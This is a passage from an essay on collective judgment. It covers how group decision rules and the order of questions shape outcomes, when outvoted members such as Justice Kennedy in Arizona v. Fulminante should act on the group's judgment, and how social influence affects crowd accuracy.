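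Pettit also allows that a new judgment may have to fit the group's past judgments in some looser sense than logical consistency. Kornhauser and Sager mention an example of Ronald Dworkin's, an ordinance that bans segregation on buses but permits it in restaurants. The two rules don't contradict each other, but it is hard to think of a principle that would justify both. If cases like this count as conflicts, conflicts are much more common, and members can disagree about whether a given case is one.

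Step 5 is strongest for groups that have to act. In office, the party must pass a budget, and if it has not decided which promise to break, its finance minister will decide for it. The party would then have given up equal say for its members without choosing to. The step is weaker for a group that only issues statements, such as a learned society whose positions conflict over a decade. Pettit says that a group may sometimes live with an inconsistency, openly or covertly, and that deception is a way to escape the pressure. An opposition party might even gain votes from incompatible promises until someone notices that they conflict.

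The argument also has less force for groups that only combine their members' wishes. Kornhauser and Sager's three friends can choose the bistro this month and the ribs next month without having to explain the change. The party's votes on a budget have to be consistent with one another, even if we think of them as wishes too.

What a group puts on record also affects how much it has to keep consistent. Kornhauser and Sager contrast Pettit, who wants a group's decisions to follow from reasons it has accepted, with Dworkin, who cares about consistency between outcomes. Dworkin's ideal judge looks for the best principle that fits the court's past results, whatever reasons earlier judges gave for them. A group that records only its decisions has fewer judgments to contradict but less guidance on new questions.

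Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that the group must give up one of the conflicting judgments, not which one.

### Letting earlier judgments settle later ones

Under the *sequential priority rule*, the group takes questions one at a time. If its earlier judgments imply an answer, it accepts that answer whatever the members now think. Otherwise it follows the majority. In September, the party's decisions on taxes and defence already rule out more spending elsewhere, so it rejects the increase that two of its three members want and ends up with A's platform.

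List (2004), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, studied how this rule affects a group's judgments. The examples and proofs below come from the 2002 working version of that article, where List calls the rule "priority to the past". Let Φ be the set of propositions the group has accepted so far and φ the next one it considers. If Φ entails φ or not-φ, the group accepts the one it entails. Otherwise, the group goes by the votes. The group's judgments are always consistent because a proposition that conflicts with Φ can never join it.

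List thinks the rule is most plausible in a few circumstances. The law may require it, as with precedent. A government may lose credibility if it breaks commitments, or find them too costly to reverse. Or the group may take the most basic questions first, as in the premise-based procedure, so that earlier judgments are also weightier. If a group takes questions as they arise, the order in which they arise determines which judgments serve as premises.

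An example adapted from List shows how much the order in which a group judges propositions matters. Three ministers consider whether to spend more on education (*p*), on health care (*q*) and on defence (*r*). They judge these three independent propositions and also their conjunction, "*p* and *q* and *r*". They agree that doing all three would require a tax rise, which none of them wants.

| | *p* (education) | *q* (health care) | *r* (defence) | *p* and *q* and *r* |
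| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minister 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Minister 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Minister 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 3–0 |

Any three of these majority judgments are consistent with one another and together rule out the fourth, so under the sequential priority rule the majority always loses on the last question.

| Last question | What the government decides |
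| --- | --- |
| *p* | More for health care and defence, not for education |
| *q* | More for education and defence, not for health care |
| *r* | More for education and health care, not for defence |
| *p* and *q* and *r* | More for all three |

The government can take the four questions in 24 orders, and each question comes last in six of them. When the conjunction comes last, the government accepts a proposition that every minister rejects. In List's own version, the government considers the tax rise directly. If the government rejects the tax rise in January and then approves more money for education and health care, it has to refuse more money for defence in April. If it considers taxes last, it adopts a tax rise that all three ministers oppose.

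### When the order matters

List calls a decision *path-dependent* if its outcome depends on the order of the questions. He proves that the order can reverse the group's answer on φ exactly when its majority judgments include one consistent set that implies φ and another that implies not-φ. The group reaches φ if it considers the propositions in the first set before anything else, and not-φ if it starts with those in the second. A majority of the ministers accepts *r*, but majorities also accept *p* and *q* and reject the conjunction, and these three judgments together imply not-*r*.

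Path dependence therefore arises from the same conflicts as the discursive dilemma, and a group whose majority votes are consistent will reach the same judgments whatever order it takes its questions in. The order matters in 42 of the 512 possible profiles, or about 8 per cent of cases if each minister is equally likely to hold any of the eight combinations of views on *p*, *q* and *r*.

The 2002 impossibility theorem implies that under any voting rule that counts members equally and requires the group to answer every question, the order in which the group takes up the questions will matter for some combinations of members' views. The order never matters if the members' views line up along a single dimension, or if the group accepts only what every member accepts.

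A high threshold short of unanimity is a partial remedy. The order of the questions can no longer reverse an answer, but it can still affect whether the group reaches one. Suppose that in a committee of nine, seven members accept *p*, seven accept *q* and five accept both, and that acceptance requires seven votes. If the committee considers "*p* and *q*" last, it accepts the conjunction because it has already accepted *p* and *q*. If it considers the conjunction first, five votes are too few, and the question stays open unless the committee returns to it.

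Path dependence gives power to whoever sets the order. A minister who wants more money for defence would want the tax question decided last, while an opponent would want defence decided last. Fixing the order in advance removes this power, but members can still gain by misreporting their views. Suppose the government considers taxes in January, education in February, health care in March and defence in April. Minister 3 favours more money for both health care and defence but cares most about defence. If Minister 3 votes against the health care increase in March, it fails, and the defence increase passes in April. List proves that members cannot gain in this way when the order makes no difference, provided that extra support never turns acceptance of a proposition into rejection.

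*Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains* shows that when voters decide issues one at a time and all vote strategically, looking ahead to later issues, they can end up with an outcome that every one of them ranks nearly last. Reordering the issues can't completely prevent this.

One person's judgments can be path-dependent too. List imagines someone inclined to accept that young people should be free to plan their own lives, that this freedom rules out compulsory national service, that national service reduces crime, and that it is justified if it reduces crime. If this person thinks about freedom first, they reject national service, and if they think about crime first, they accept it. Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, use the same model to explain why people choose differently when the same problem is presented differently. An individual can resolve the inconsistency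 by thinking harder and dropping one of the beliefs. The ministers can't, since each of them is already consistent.

### Evidence against an earlier judgment

Pettit objects that a group following the sequential priority rule never weighs new evidence against its earlier judgments. When an argument leads to a conclusion that members have good reason to reject, it is sometimes sensible to give up one of its premises, but the rule prevents the group from doing so.

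A company board might accept, by two votes to one each time, that a machine is safe and that its operators are well trained. Everyone on the board agrees that a safe machine with well-trained operators will not cause an accident. If an accident then happens, the rule, applied strictly, requires the board to deny it, because the board's earlier judgments imply that it didn't happen.

No board would do that, and a sensible one would exempt plain observations from the rule. It would then have to drop one of its earlier judgments. It could not work out which one from its past votes, but its members could vote again. Suppose A had accepted only that the machine was safe, B only that the operators were well trained, and C both. The accident gives A and B no reason to change their minds, but C has to give up one of the two beliefs. If C decides that the training was poor, the board will find in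 a new vote that the machine was safe and the operators were badly trained.

The objection is less serious when earlier judgments are commitments rather than findings of fact. Evidence cannot show that the party's tax promise was false, although the party may have good reasons to regret it.

### Pettit's straw-vote procedure

Pettit proposes a procedure that lets a group revise any of its judgments, old or new. It relies on a *straw vote*, a provisional vote that does not yet commit the group. His ten steps come down to five stages:

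1. Members discuss the new question and take a provisional vote.
2. They check the result against the group's record. If it fits, it becomes the group's judgment.
3. If it doesn't fit, they identify the judgments that cannot all stand together, including the provisional one, and discuss which to give up.
4. They take a fresh vote on the possible revisions. The group adopts the winner and corrects its record.
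5. If no revision wins, the group must return to the discussion or settle the matter in some other way.

In September, the party's provisional vote is 2–1 for more spending outside defence. The check shows that this conflicts with the March and June decisions taken together, so the party has three possible revisions:

| Judgment to give up | Platform that results | Member who already holds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
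| No tax rise (March) | Raise taxes and both kinds of spending | C |
| More for defence (June) | Raise other spending, cut defence, keep taxes as they are | B |
| More for other spending (September) | Raise defence spending, cut other spending, keep taxes as they are | A |

The procedure makes the party choose openly between three coherent platforms. The sequential priority rule would have given the party A's platform only because taxes and defence came up first.

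The procedure works only if members know what the group already holds. A, B and C each hold consistent views, so they would not find the group's contradiction by examining their own, and a clerk would not find it by counting votes correctly. Someone has to check whether the group's judgments are consistent with one another. The group therefore needs to keep a written record that members can consult and tell new members about it. Otherwise, if the delegates in September are not the ones who voted in March, they might unanimously contradict the March decision without realising it.

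Checking a record for consistency gets harder as the number of judgments grows. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* describes a procedure by Bezalel Peleg and Shmuel Zamir that takes majority votes in a fixed order and checks consistency at each step, much like the sequential priority rule. The paper shows that the check can be efficient for a certain kind of agenda about possibility and necessity. An ordinary committee with a long record will have to rely on a secretary or legal adviser, who gains some influence by deciding which conflicts to report.

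### Cycles, control of the agenda and deadlock

The party's new vote may end in a tie. If each member votes for the platform they already hold, each of the three revisions gets one vote. Choosing the revision that overrules the narrowest majority wouldn't break the tie, because all three majorities were 2–1.

The party could vote on the platforms two at a time, but the majority preferences may then form a cycle. Suppose A cares most about taxes, B about other spending and C about defence. A's second choice is B's platform, which also avoids a tax rise. B's second choice is C's platform, which also raises other spending. C's second choice is A's platform, which also raises defence spending. Then A and C prefer A's platform to B's, A and B prefer B's to C's, and B and C prefer C's to A's.

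In that case the chair can decide the result. If the chair puts two platforms to a vote and then puts the winner against the third, the platform held back for the second vote always wins. The sequential priority rule also gives power to whoever sets the order, though under that rule the majority loses on whichever question comes last.

Not every disagreement produces a circle. If A and B both care most about taxes, they both put C's platform last. C then has the deciding vote between A's platform and B's, even though the party has just rejected C's view on taxes.

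When no revision wins, the group needs a fallback, and members will take it into account when they vote:

- If the record stands, the party adopts A's platform, so A has no reason to compromise.
- If the question stays open, the party has no position on other spending. That may be tolerable in opposition but not in office.
- If the chair or an executive committee decides, members no longer have an equal say.

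A group should choose its fallback for deadlocks before it knows which conflict will arise, just as a court should choose its voting method before it hears a case. Otherwise, members who disagree about taxes will each argue for the fallback that favors their side.

The group may also reopen matters too often. A revision goes on the record like any other judgment, so a later vote can undo it. The party might drop its tax promise one September and restore it the next. It could require a two-thirds majority to overturn anything on the record, which would make reversals rarer but also make old mistakes harder to correct. Raising the threshold further would bring the party closer to the sequential priority rule.

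Discussion might resolve some of these conflicts before the fresh vote. In *Collectivizing Public Reason*, Moen defends a deliberative procedure for groups whose judgments on reasons and decisions conflict, arguing that it encourages members to share information and leads to the outcomes most acceptable to them. Sharing information would help the board with the accident, because C needs to know whether the machine or the training was at fault. It would help the party less, since A, B and C may agree on every fact about the budget and still want different things. Members also learn from the straw vote what their colleagues think, which may change their own opinions before they vote again. A member who loses the fresh vote still has to decide whether to accept the revised judgment.

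## When a member should act on the group's judgment against their own

A member who loses a vote may still have to act on the result. A judge who is outvoted on one issue must still vote on the next, and an employee who opposed a decision may have to carry it out. In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), a murder case, one U.S. Supreme Court justice accepted a finding he thought was wrong, and this decided the result.

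### Three majorities in one case

Oreste Fulminante was in a federal prison in New York when another inmate, Anthony Sarivola, asked him about a rumour that he had killed a child in Arizona. Sarivola was a paid FBI informant posing as an organised-crime figure. He offered to protect Fulminante from other prisoners if he told the truth, and Fulminante said he had murdered his eleven-year-old stepdaughter. After Fulminante's release, he also confessed to Sarivola's fiancée. An Arizona jury heard both confessions and convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to death. Arizona's supreme court ordered a new trial without the first confession, and the state appealed.

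The nine justices faced three questions:

- Did Sarivola's offer coerce the confession?
- If a jury has heard a coerced confession, can the conviction stand when the error was harmless, meaning that beyond reasonable doubt it made no difference?
- If so, was the error harmless in this case?

Fulminante was entitled to a new trial if the confession was coerced, unless the answer to both of the other questions was yes.

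| Justices | Coerced? | Can such an error be harmless? | Harmless here? | Result on their own views | Actual vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | Yes | No | No | New trial | New trial |
| Scalia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Conviction stands | Conviction stands |
| Kennedy | No | Yes | No | Conviction stands | New trial |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | No | Yes | Yes | Conviction stands | Conviction stands |
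| Souter | No | Yes | No stated view | Conviction stands | Conviction stands |
| Court | Yes, 5–4 | Yes, 5–4 | No, 5–3 | Conviction stands, 5–4 | New trial, 5–4 |

Welch (1992), in *Fifth Amendment--Harmless Error Analysis Applied to Coerced Confessions*, lists the same three majorities. If each justice had followed only their own views, the conviction would have stood by five votes to four, because Rehnquist, O'Connor, Souter and Kennedy saw no coercion and therefore no error, and Scalia thought the error was harmless.

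Justice Anthony Kennedy was the only justice whose vote differed from the result his own views implied. He wrote that he did not think the confession was coerced, but that his view did not command a majority. He then accepted the finding of the five who disagreed with him, to give "a clear mandate to the Arizona Supreme Court in this capital case". Had he voted on his own view of the confession, the Court would have told the Arizona judges that they were right about the coercion but wrong to order a new trial, although only three justices thought the error was harmless.

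The other four justices in the last majority also accepted a ruling they opposed. Justice Byron White wrote for them that a coerced confession can never be harmless. But because five justices had decided otherwise, he considered whether this one was harmless and concluded that the state had not shown that it was. This changed none of their votes, because they favoured a new trial either way, but it gave the Court a majority on the third question. If they had refused to consider that question, Kennedy alone would have held both that the harmless-error rule applied and that the error was not harmless.

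The second and third questions can be combined into one, whether Fulminante needed a new trial if the confession was coerced. White, the three justices who joined him, and Kennedy answered yes. So five justices found coercion, five thought that coercion would require a new trial, and only four thought both. The votes follow the same pattern as in the contract case, with Scalia and Kennedy in the places of the two dissenting judges.

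### Deferring in some cases and not in others

Two years earlier, in *Pennsylvania v. Union Gas Co.* (1989), White had done what Kennedy did, and he cited his own opinion in that case when he took up the third question. The Court had to decide in *Union Gas* whether a company could sue a state over the cost of an environmental clean-up. It could only if the statute allowed such suits and the Constitution let Congress allow them.

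| Justices | Does the statute allow the suit? | Does the Constitution permit this? | Result on their own views |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brennan, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | Yes | Yes | State can be sued |
| Scalia | Yes | No | State cannot be sued |
| White | No | Yes | State cannot be sued |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor, Kennedy | No | No | State cannot be sued |
| Court | Yes, 5–4 | Yes, 5–4 | State cannot be sued, 5–4 |

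White argued for six pages that the statute did not allow the suit. He then noted that a majority disagreed, wrote "I accept that judgment", and voted that the state could be sued. Rogers (1991), in *I Vote This Way Because I'm Wrong*, points out that Scalia could have accepted the majority's judgment on the Constitution in the same way, but he followed his own view and dissented. Neither justice explained why he did or did not defer to the majority.

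Rogers looked for precedents and found about 150 Supreme Court cases in which a justice could have changed the result by deferring to colleagues on an issue but did not, and six in which justices apparently voted against their own view of the law. He concluded that justices should never vote against their own view, because doing so makes the law less determinate. In a note added as the article went to press, he described Kennedy's vote in *Fulminante* as analogous to White's.

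The objection is strong against justices who defer in some cases and not in others without explaining why. In *Union Gas*, the same nine opinions produce one result if White gives way and the opposite result if nobody does, so the outcome depends on one justice's unstated policy. But a court's results would also be predictable if its members always deferred on the issues they lost. That would be the premise-based procedure, just as Rogers's rule gives the conclusion-based one. His rule also has a drawback in this case, because the company would have lost even though the Court would have held that the statute allows such suits and that the Constitution permits them.

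White and Kennedy both gave up the result that their own reasoning supported, and both said in print what they thought. They differ in both respects from the judge who misreports a view of the contract to get the verdict they prefer.

### Must the member believe it?

Kennedy based his vote on a finding he did not believe. Four accounts of joint action give different reasons why a member might owe it to the group to do this.

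Pettit argues that a group's judgment guides its members only when they think of the group as "we". An employee who knows only that "the company judges the danger to be serious" has no more reason to act on that judgment than on a rival company's. Employees who also think "we are that company" see the judgment as "ours" and take it as a premise in their reasoning, whatever they believe privately.

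Pettit holds that the individual has priority and decides each time whether to act for the group. He denies that the group's standpoint takes over a person's mind, and he rejects the view, which he associates with the philosopher Carol Rovane, that the person and the group argue as equals inside one head. He reasons that people mostly control which groups they join and leave, and that others address the individual, calling on Jones to do what the group requires and congratulating Jones for doing it. He adds that acting for the group is rational for a person only if it serves that person's own preferences, which can include a wish to see the group succeed.

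Margaret Gilbert puts more weight on what members owe one another. On her account, a group believes something when its members are jointly committed to believing it "as a body". Each must then help the group to act and speak as a single believer. A member who flatly contradicts the group's view while speaking as a member gives the others a right to complain, but they can say "personally, I disagree" without breaking the commitment. Because the members made the commitment together, none can normally cancel it alone.

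Kirk Ludwig, who explains what groups do entirely by what individuals intend, holds that members commit themselves before the vote. On his view, anyone who takes part sincerely already has a conditional intention to do their share in whatever the majority chooses. Members learn from the result what they have to do, and they need not acquire a new obligation to a separate group.

Michael Bratman explains shared action in terms of plans. As Pettit summarises it, two people share an intention to do something if each intends that they do it, each intends this because both do, and both know all this. They can have quite different reasons. Someone who plans to run a company jointly with others, and knows that the plan requires a cost-cutting measure, is inconsistent if they also plan to block the measure. Bratman does not think that sharing an intention by itself creates an obligation, though people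 who act together have usually given one another assurances that do.

| Account | Must the member believe the group's judgment? | What the member must do | How the member can stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pettit | No | Reason from it when acting for the group | Decide not to act for the group |
| Gilbert | No | Uphold it when acting or speaking as a member | Get the others' agreement |
| Ludwig | No | Do their share in what the vote selects | Drop the intention |
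| Bratman | No | Fit their own plans to the shared one | Change plans, subject to any promises |

None of the four requires a member to believe the group's judgment. (Colleagues' votes can also be evidence that a member is mistaken, but that is a reason to change one's mind, and Kennedy did not change his.) The main disagreement is about leaving. For Ludwig and Bratman, a member who changes plans may break a promise or let people down, but is not otherwise bound by the group's judgment. For Gilbert, a member who walks away without the others' consent wrongs them, even if nobody made an explicit promise.

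### Carrying out what everyone opposed

Pettit's example of the employees is a hard case for all four accounts. The employees vote on three premises and so commit themselves to a pay sacrifice that each of them opposes. Pettit imagines the chairperson announcing "our intention is fixed" when the votes are in. At that moment no employee intends that the company give up the pay rise, or intends to help. They form those intentions later, if at all.

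On Ludwig's account, the employees are committed to the sacrifice only if they intended beforehand to support whatever their procedure produced, including a result that nobody wanted. An intention to support whatever the majority chooses does not cover the sacrifice, because no majority chose it. Bratman's account similarly requires a broader shared plan, to settle the matter on those three points and act on the answer, because the employees share no intention to make the sacrifice. A group that uses the premise-based procedure should therefore ask its members, before any vote, whether they accept that the procedure can overrule all of them.

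Suppose the members did accept it, but each of them then refuses to sign the new pay agreement. Pettit, in *Akrasia, collective and individual*, calls this kind of failure akrasia, the Greek term for weakness of will. An agent is akratic if its beliefs, aims or intentions require a certain response and it fails to respond even though nothing abnormal stands in the way. The company has accepted all three premises, and its members agreed that these settle the question. It has the money and can buy the equipment, so it is akratic if it does nothing. It would not be akratic if it failed to act because the only supplier had gone out of business.

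A crowd at a bus stop cannot be akratic, because it has no judgments to act against. Pettit thinks a group also cannot be akratic if it does not hold its judgments to a common standard of consistency. He describes akrasia as a disorder in an agent's constitution, in which the agent claims a unity that it fails to achieve.

Pettit, quoted in Silver's *Corporate Weakness of Will* (2024), thinks that "personal virtue is as likely as personal vice" to make members resist the group's judgment. Employee A, for example, may refuse because A sincerely thinks the equipment is useless and the money would be better spent elsewhere. The company can therefore fail to do what it has judged best even when each employee does what they judge best.

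Silver doubts that this is weakness of will. If members go their own way for their own reasons, the company may be failing to respond to its reasons, much as a person acting under a compulsion does. Pettit can answer part of this objection, because he counts ineradicable compulsions as abnormal conditions, which rule out weakness of will. The rest of the objection depends on who refuses to act. If one clerk refuses to process the new pay scale, it is more natural to say that the clerk has let the company down than that the company is weak-willed. If all the owners refuse, nobody is left whom we could describe as the company trying to act and meeting resistance.

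Silver also finds Pettit's explanation too narrow, as does Hernandez Flowerman (2024) in *Weakness of Political Will*. Silver imagines a furniture company that announces a commitment to diverse hiring and seven years later has made no progress. Its managers have not rejected the policy, but they hire as they always have, and some had no part in adopting it. Silver thinks such habits are the usual source of corporate weakness. Hernandez Flowerman adds that a group can fail even when its procedures and members all work as they should. Her example is the United States government's inaction on climate change, where party competition gives each side good reasons to block the other's proposals. She distinguishes failures to commit to an aim, to see the available options correctly, to turn a judgment into a decision, and to carry out a decision.

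The employees' refusal is a failure to carry out a decision. The difference between refusing a policy and forgetting it matters to a chair, because reminders won't help with members who reject the policy, and arguing about duty won't help with managers who have forgotten it.

The employees can also avoid the sacrifice without weakness of will by meeting again and changing the company's judgment. On Gilbert's account, the three of them can release one another from a commitment that none of them could cancel alone. To be consistent, they would have to withdraw one of the three premises or their agreement that the premises settle the matter. If they do so openly, the company has revised its judgment. If they say nothing and simply don't sign, the company is still committed on record to a sacrifice that it isn't making.

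### Conscience, responsibility and dissent

Deference can require members to take part in something they think is wrong. Pettit replies that the individual always makes the final decision, and that a refusal can be admirable even though it leaves the group akratic. This view protects conscience but gives little guidance on when to refuse.

The harm a mistake would do is a better guide to when a judge should defer. If the majority in *Fulminante* was wrong about the coercion, Kennedy's vote forced Arizona to hold another trial without one piece of evidence, but the state could still convict. Suppose, though, that the appellant in the retrial case faces execution. If the two judges who favour a retrial deferred on the grounds on which they were outvoted, they would help uphold a death sentence they think unlawful, and no later court could undo the mistake once the state had carried out the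 sentence. A judge can consistently defer in the first case and refuse in the second.

Someone may also ask why a majority of one should have this authority. According to *Five to Four* (2014), people usually defend majority decision as efficient, as likely to reach the best answer, or as fair to political equals, and it is hard to see how these defences apply to courts. Kennedy's own reason was practical, since the Arizona court needed one clear instruction. Equality is a better argument in the employees' case, because they own the company together. But it supports deferring to majorities on the premises only if the employees agreed to decide that way, since in an equal vote on the sacrifice itself they would have rejected it by three to none.

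Another worry is that members will use the group's decision as an excuse. Employee B might say, "I only did what the company decided." But if the individual decides whether to act for the group, as Pettit thinks, then B has to answer for that decision. B voted against the view that the danger is serious, so B does not have to answer for that view. Silver notes that many defenders of corporate responsibility think a firm can be to blame when none of its members is. Even if they are right, a particular member may still be to blame when the firm is.

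The question is harder for members who never voted. Pettit counts people as endorsing a procedure if they could leave or object, everyone knows this, and they do neither. This is reasonable for a member of a hiking club, but much less so for an employee who would lose their livelihood by leaving, because their silence is weak evidence of endorsement.

The last objection is that deference destroys honest dissent. If Kennedy had recorded a vote for coercion, the count would have been 6–3, and nobody would have known that the Court was split 5–4. The group would also have lost one member's independent judgment. Members should therefore state their own judgment on each premise first and defer only when applying the result. Kennedy did this. He could also answer the third question honestly, because he could judge what should follow from coercion without believing that it had occurred. Welch reached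 the same three conclusions as Kennedy and notes that they are consistent.

This works only if the group keeps a record of its disagreements. Rich and Knowlton (2025), in *Courts as Multivocal Group Agents*, argue that courts such as the Supreme Court of Canada do this better than most groups. These courts publish each judge's reasons along with the outcome, including the minority's reasons, which can influence later law. Rich and Knowlton think these courts can therefore accept majorities on the issues that don't match the outcome. On that view, Kennedy had less need to defer, because the Court's findings and its judgment could both have stood. But the Court still had to grant or deny Fulminante a new trial, and publishing the disagreement would not have shown the Arizona court how to explain the result.

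Rich and Knowlton also point out that publishing dissents is a choice. Italian courts don't reveal disagreements among their judges, and India's Supreme Court is mostly unanimous because judges customarily defer to senior colleagues. In such a court, an outsider cannot tell whether a judge who went along with a ruling agreed with it.

### A test for the member

A member who is asked to act on a judgment they reject can go through these questions:

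1. Did the group reach the judgment by a procedure that I accepted, or could realistically have challenged or left?
2. Did I state my own view before the count, and is it on record?
3. Will I have to act on the judgment, or to say that I believe it?
4. If the group is wrong, how bad is the harm I would help to cause, and can anyone undo it?
5. Do I know something that the others did not know when they voted?
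6. Would I also defer if this gave a result I liked less?

A member should normally act on the group's judgment if the procedure was fair, their view is on record, nobody is asking them to lie, the harm is limited and they have no new evidence. They should also check their own motives, because someone who defers only when it suits them is going by the result, not the procedure. A member who has new evidence should ask the group to reconsider before acting. If the harm is too great, the member should refuse openly, so that the group can find someone else or change its decision.

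Kennedy passes on the first five counts. Only a series of cases could show whether he passes on the sixth.

The answer differs for each of the three employees. Employee B loses some pay for a precaution B considers unnecessary, which is an ordinary part of belonging to a group. Employee A, who thinks the equipment doesn't work, can help install it and should report any test it fails, but should not sign a certificate saying it protects people. A can truthfully say the company has judged it effective.

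The other two employees outvoted C on whether the loss of pay is bearable, and C would suffer most if they were wrong. C has good grounds to ask for an exemption or a new vote, and to refuse to sign until the others have heard C's case.

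## How a group's apparent view changes what members judge

Justice Kennedy could accept his colleagues' finding of coercion and still report his own view, because he kept the two apart. That is harder for members who learn what the others think before they have made up their own minds. Suppose Judge A in the contract case leans towards thinking there was no breach, and then hears B and C say that there was. A might change sides for three reasons:

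| What moves A | Does A's own belief change? | Would a secret ballot prevent it? | Is it a good reason? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taking B's and C's votes as evidence | Yes | No | Yes, if B and C judged for themselves |
| Wanting to fit in | Not necessarily | Largely | No |
| Making the premises fit a verdict the court seems to have reached | Yes | No | Only if there is separate support for the verdict |

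Psychologists call learning from others' answers *informational influence* and agreeing to gain approval *normative influence*. The terms come from Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), which criticized earlier researchers for lumping different kinds of influence together.

### Colleagues' votes as evidence

If all three judges have a 0.7 probability of being right and a breach was as likely as not before anyone voted, A's "no" and one colleague's "yes" cancel out. The other colleague's "yes" makes the probability of a breach 0.7, so A should change sides. A now believes that there was a breach, so this is not deference.

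The same reasoning gives a probability of 0.7 for the contract but only 0.49 for liability. If A turns each number separately into a yes or a no, A ends up with the same contradiction as the court. *Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision* (Wenmackers, Vanpoucke and Douven, 2012) studies a related risk in a mathematical model. Each member starts with consistent beliefs about several issues and then averages them with the beliefs of like-minded colleagues. The chance that a member ends up with contradictory beliefs is below 2 per cent, and it shrinks as the group or the number of issues grows. However, the model covers only one round of revision and assumes that every consistent starting position is equally likely.

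Colleagues' votes are weaker evidence if one colleague copied the other. Suppose B voted first and C had an even chance of copying B's vote. Their two votes, combined with A's own "no", then put the probability of a breach at only 0.57. If C always copies B, A has one independent vote on each side and no reason to change.

### What copying does to a vote on the premises

Copying also makes the group less accurate. Suppose three members, each with a 0.7 probability of judging correctly, vote aloud on one premise. The second and third each copy the first with probability 0.5 and otherwise judge for themselves.

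| What the second and third members do | How often | Chance that the majority is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one copies | 0.75 | 0.700 |
| Neither copies | 0.25 | 0.784 |
| Overall | | 0.721 |

If anyone copies the first member, the two of them form a majority, so the group is right only as often as the first member is. The group's accuracy is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.784 = 0.721, compared with 0.784 when everyone votes independently. Each member is still right 70 per cent of the time, so testing the members one by one would not reveal the group's loss of accuracy.

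Adding members barely helps if they often copy the first speaker. If everyone after the first speaker copies with probability 0.5, a group of eleven is right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent if nobody copies. A group of 101 is right 70 per cent of the time, when without copying it would nearly always be right. When the first speaker is wrong, each later member is right with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so most of the group will probably be wrong too. A large group can reliably outvote a mistaken first speaker only if members copy less than about 29 per cent of the time.

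This weakens the case for voting on the premises. When both premises are true, three independent members recognise this with probability 0.615 if they vote on the premises and 0.485 if they vote on the conclusion. If they copy as described, on premises or on verdicts, the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.49, so voting on the premises loses most of its advantage. Averaged over the four possible states of the world, the probability of a correct conclusion falls from about 0.81 to about 0.76 under both procedures.

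Copying reduces accuracy more in large groups, where independent members who vote on the premises are almost always right. With this much copying, either procedure gives the first speaker's verdict, which is right about three-quarters of the time. The accuracy argument for voting on premises therefore assumes that members judge each premise mostly on their own. Pettit's argument about answering for reasons does not depend on this assumption, though a court's reasons are less impressive if they come from only one judge.

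### Does seeing other people's answers help?

People don't copy others at a fixed rate, so experiments are needed to measure the size of the effect. In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* (2020), Vincenz Frey and Arnout van de Rijt had people choose between two answers to factual questions, either independently or in turn with earlier votes visible. They found that majorities were more often wrong when people voted in turn. The appendix gives results by session for 25 questions. In the first four sessions listed, independent majorities were right 91 times out of 100, and majorities that voted in turn were right 78 times.

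Individual votes became more accurate on average when people could see earlier ones, as expected if people treat votes as evidence. But the majority became less accurate because voters repeated one another's mistakes. In a second experiment, 100 people answered each question online. According to *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative*, a summary by the European University Institute, later voters eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions. When the first few people got a difficult question wrong, the majority was still wrong after 100 votes.

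Most other experiments use numerical estimates. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of twelve, to estimate figures such as the number of murders registered in Switzerland in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. Depending on the question, students saw the average of the group's previous answers, all of the individual answers, or neither.

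When students saw others' answers, their estimates moved closer together, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The correct answer also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range of estimates, and the students became more confident. An outsider who consulted such a group would wrongly take its close agreement and high confidence as signs of accuracy.

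In *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, Becker (2018) reports a larger experiment, run with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola, that had a more favourable result. They recruited 1,360 people online and placed most of them in networks of 40. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a plate of food, and revised their answers twice after seeing the average answer of the people they were connected to. In some networks everyone had the same number of connections, while in others one randomly chosen person had far more than the rest.

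In the equal networks, the average individual's error fell by 23 per cent and the error of the group's average by 10 per cent. The group improved because people whose first answers were more accurate revised them less, so they had more influence on the final average. The centralised networks did not reliably improve. The error of the group's average fell by 43 per cent when the central person's answer pulled the group towards the truth, and rose by 19 per cent when it pulled the group away. Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect the improvement he found.

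In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that having one central voice can help a group when a few members' first guesses are wildly wrong, because those guesses distort a simple average. This matters for committees that estimate costs, but less for votes on a premise, where members can only answer yes or no and so can't give extreme answers.

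These results conflict less than they seem to, because an exchange of views can make the members' estimates more accurate on average while making the group's average less accurate. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, start from the identity that the members' average squared error equals the squared error of the group's average plus the variance of the estimates. Suppose three members estimate a cost whose true value is 100.

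| | Estimates | Group's average | Group's squared error | Variance | Members' average squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before discussion | 90, 100, 140 | 110 | 100 | 467 | 567 |
| After discussion | 105, 110, 121 | 112 | 144 | 45 | 189 |

A group's average estimate can move further from the truth while its members move so much closer together that a typical member's estimate becomes much better. Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed 2,236 trials from six earlier papers and found that estimates converged in 90 per cent of the trials. Individuals who revised their answers were usually more likely to improve than to get worse, even when their group's average got worse. The exception was centralised networks whose average got worse, where they did no better than chance.

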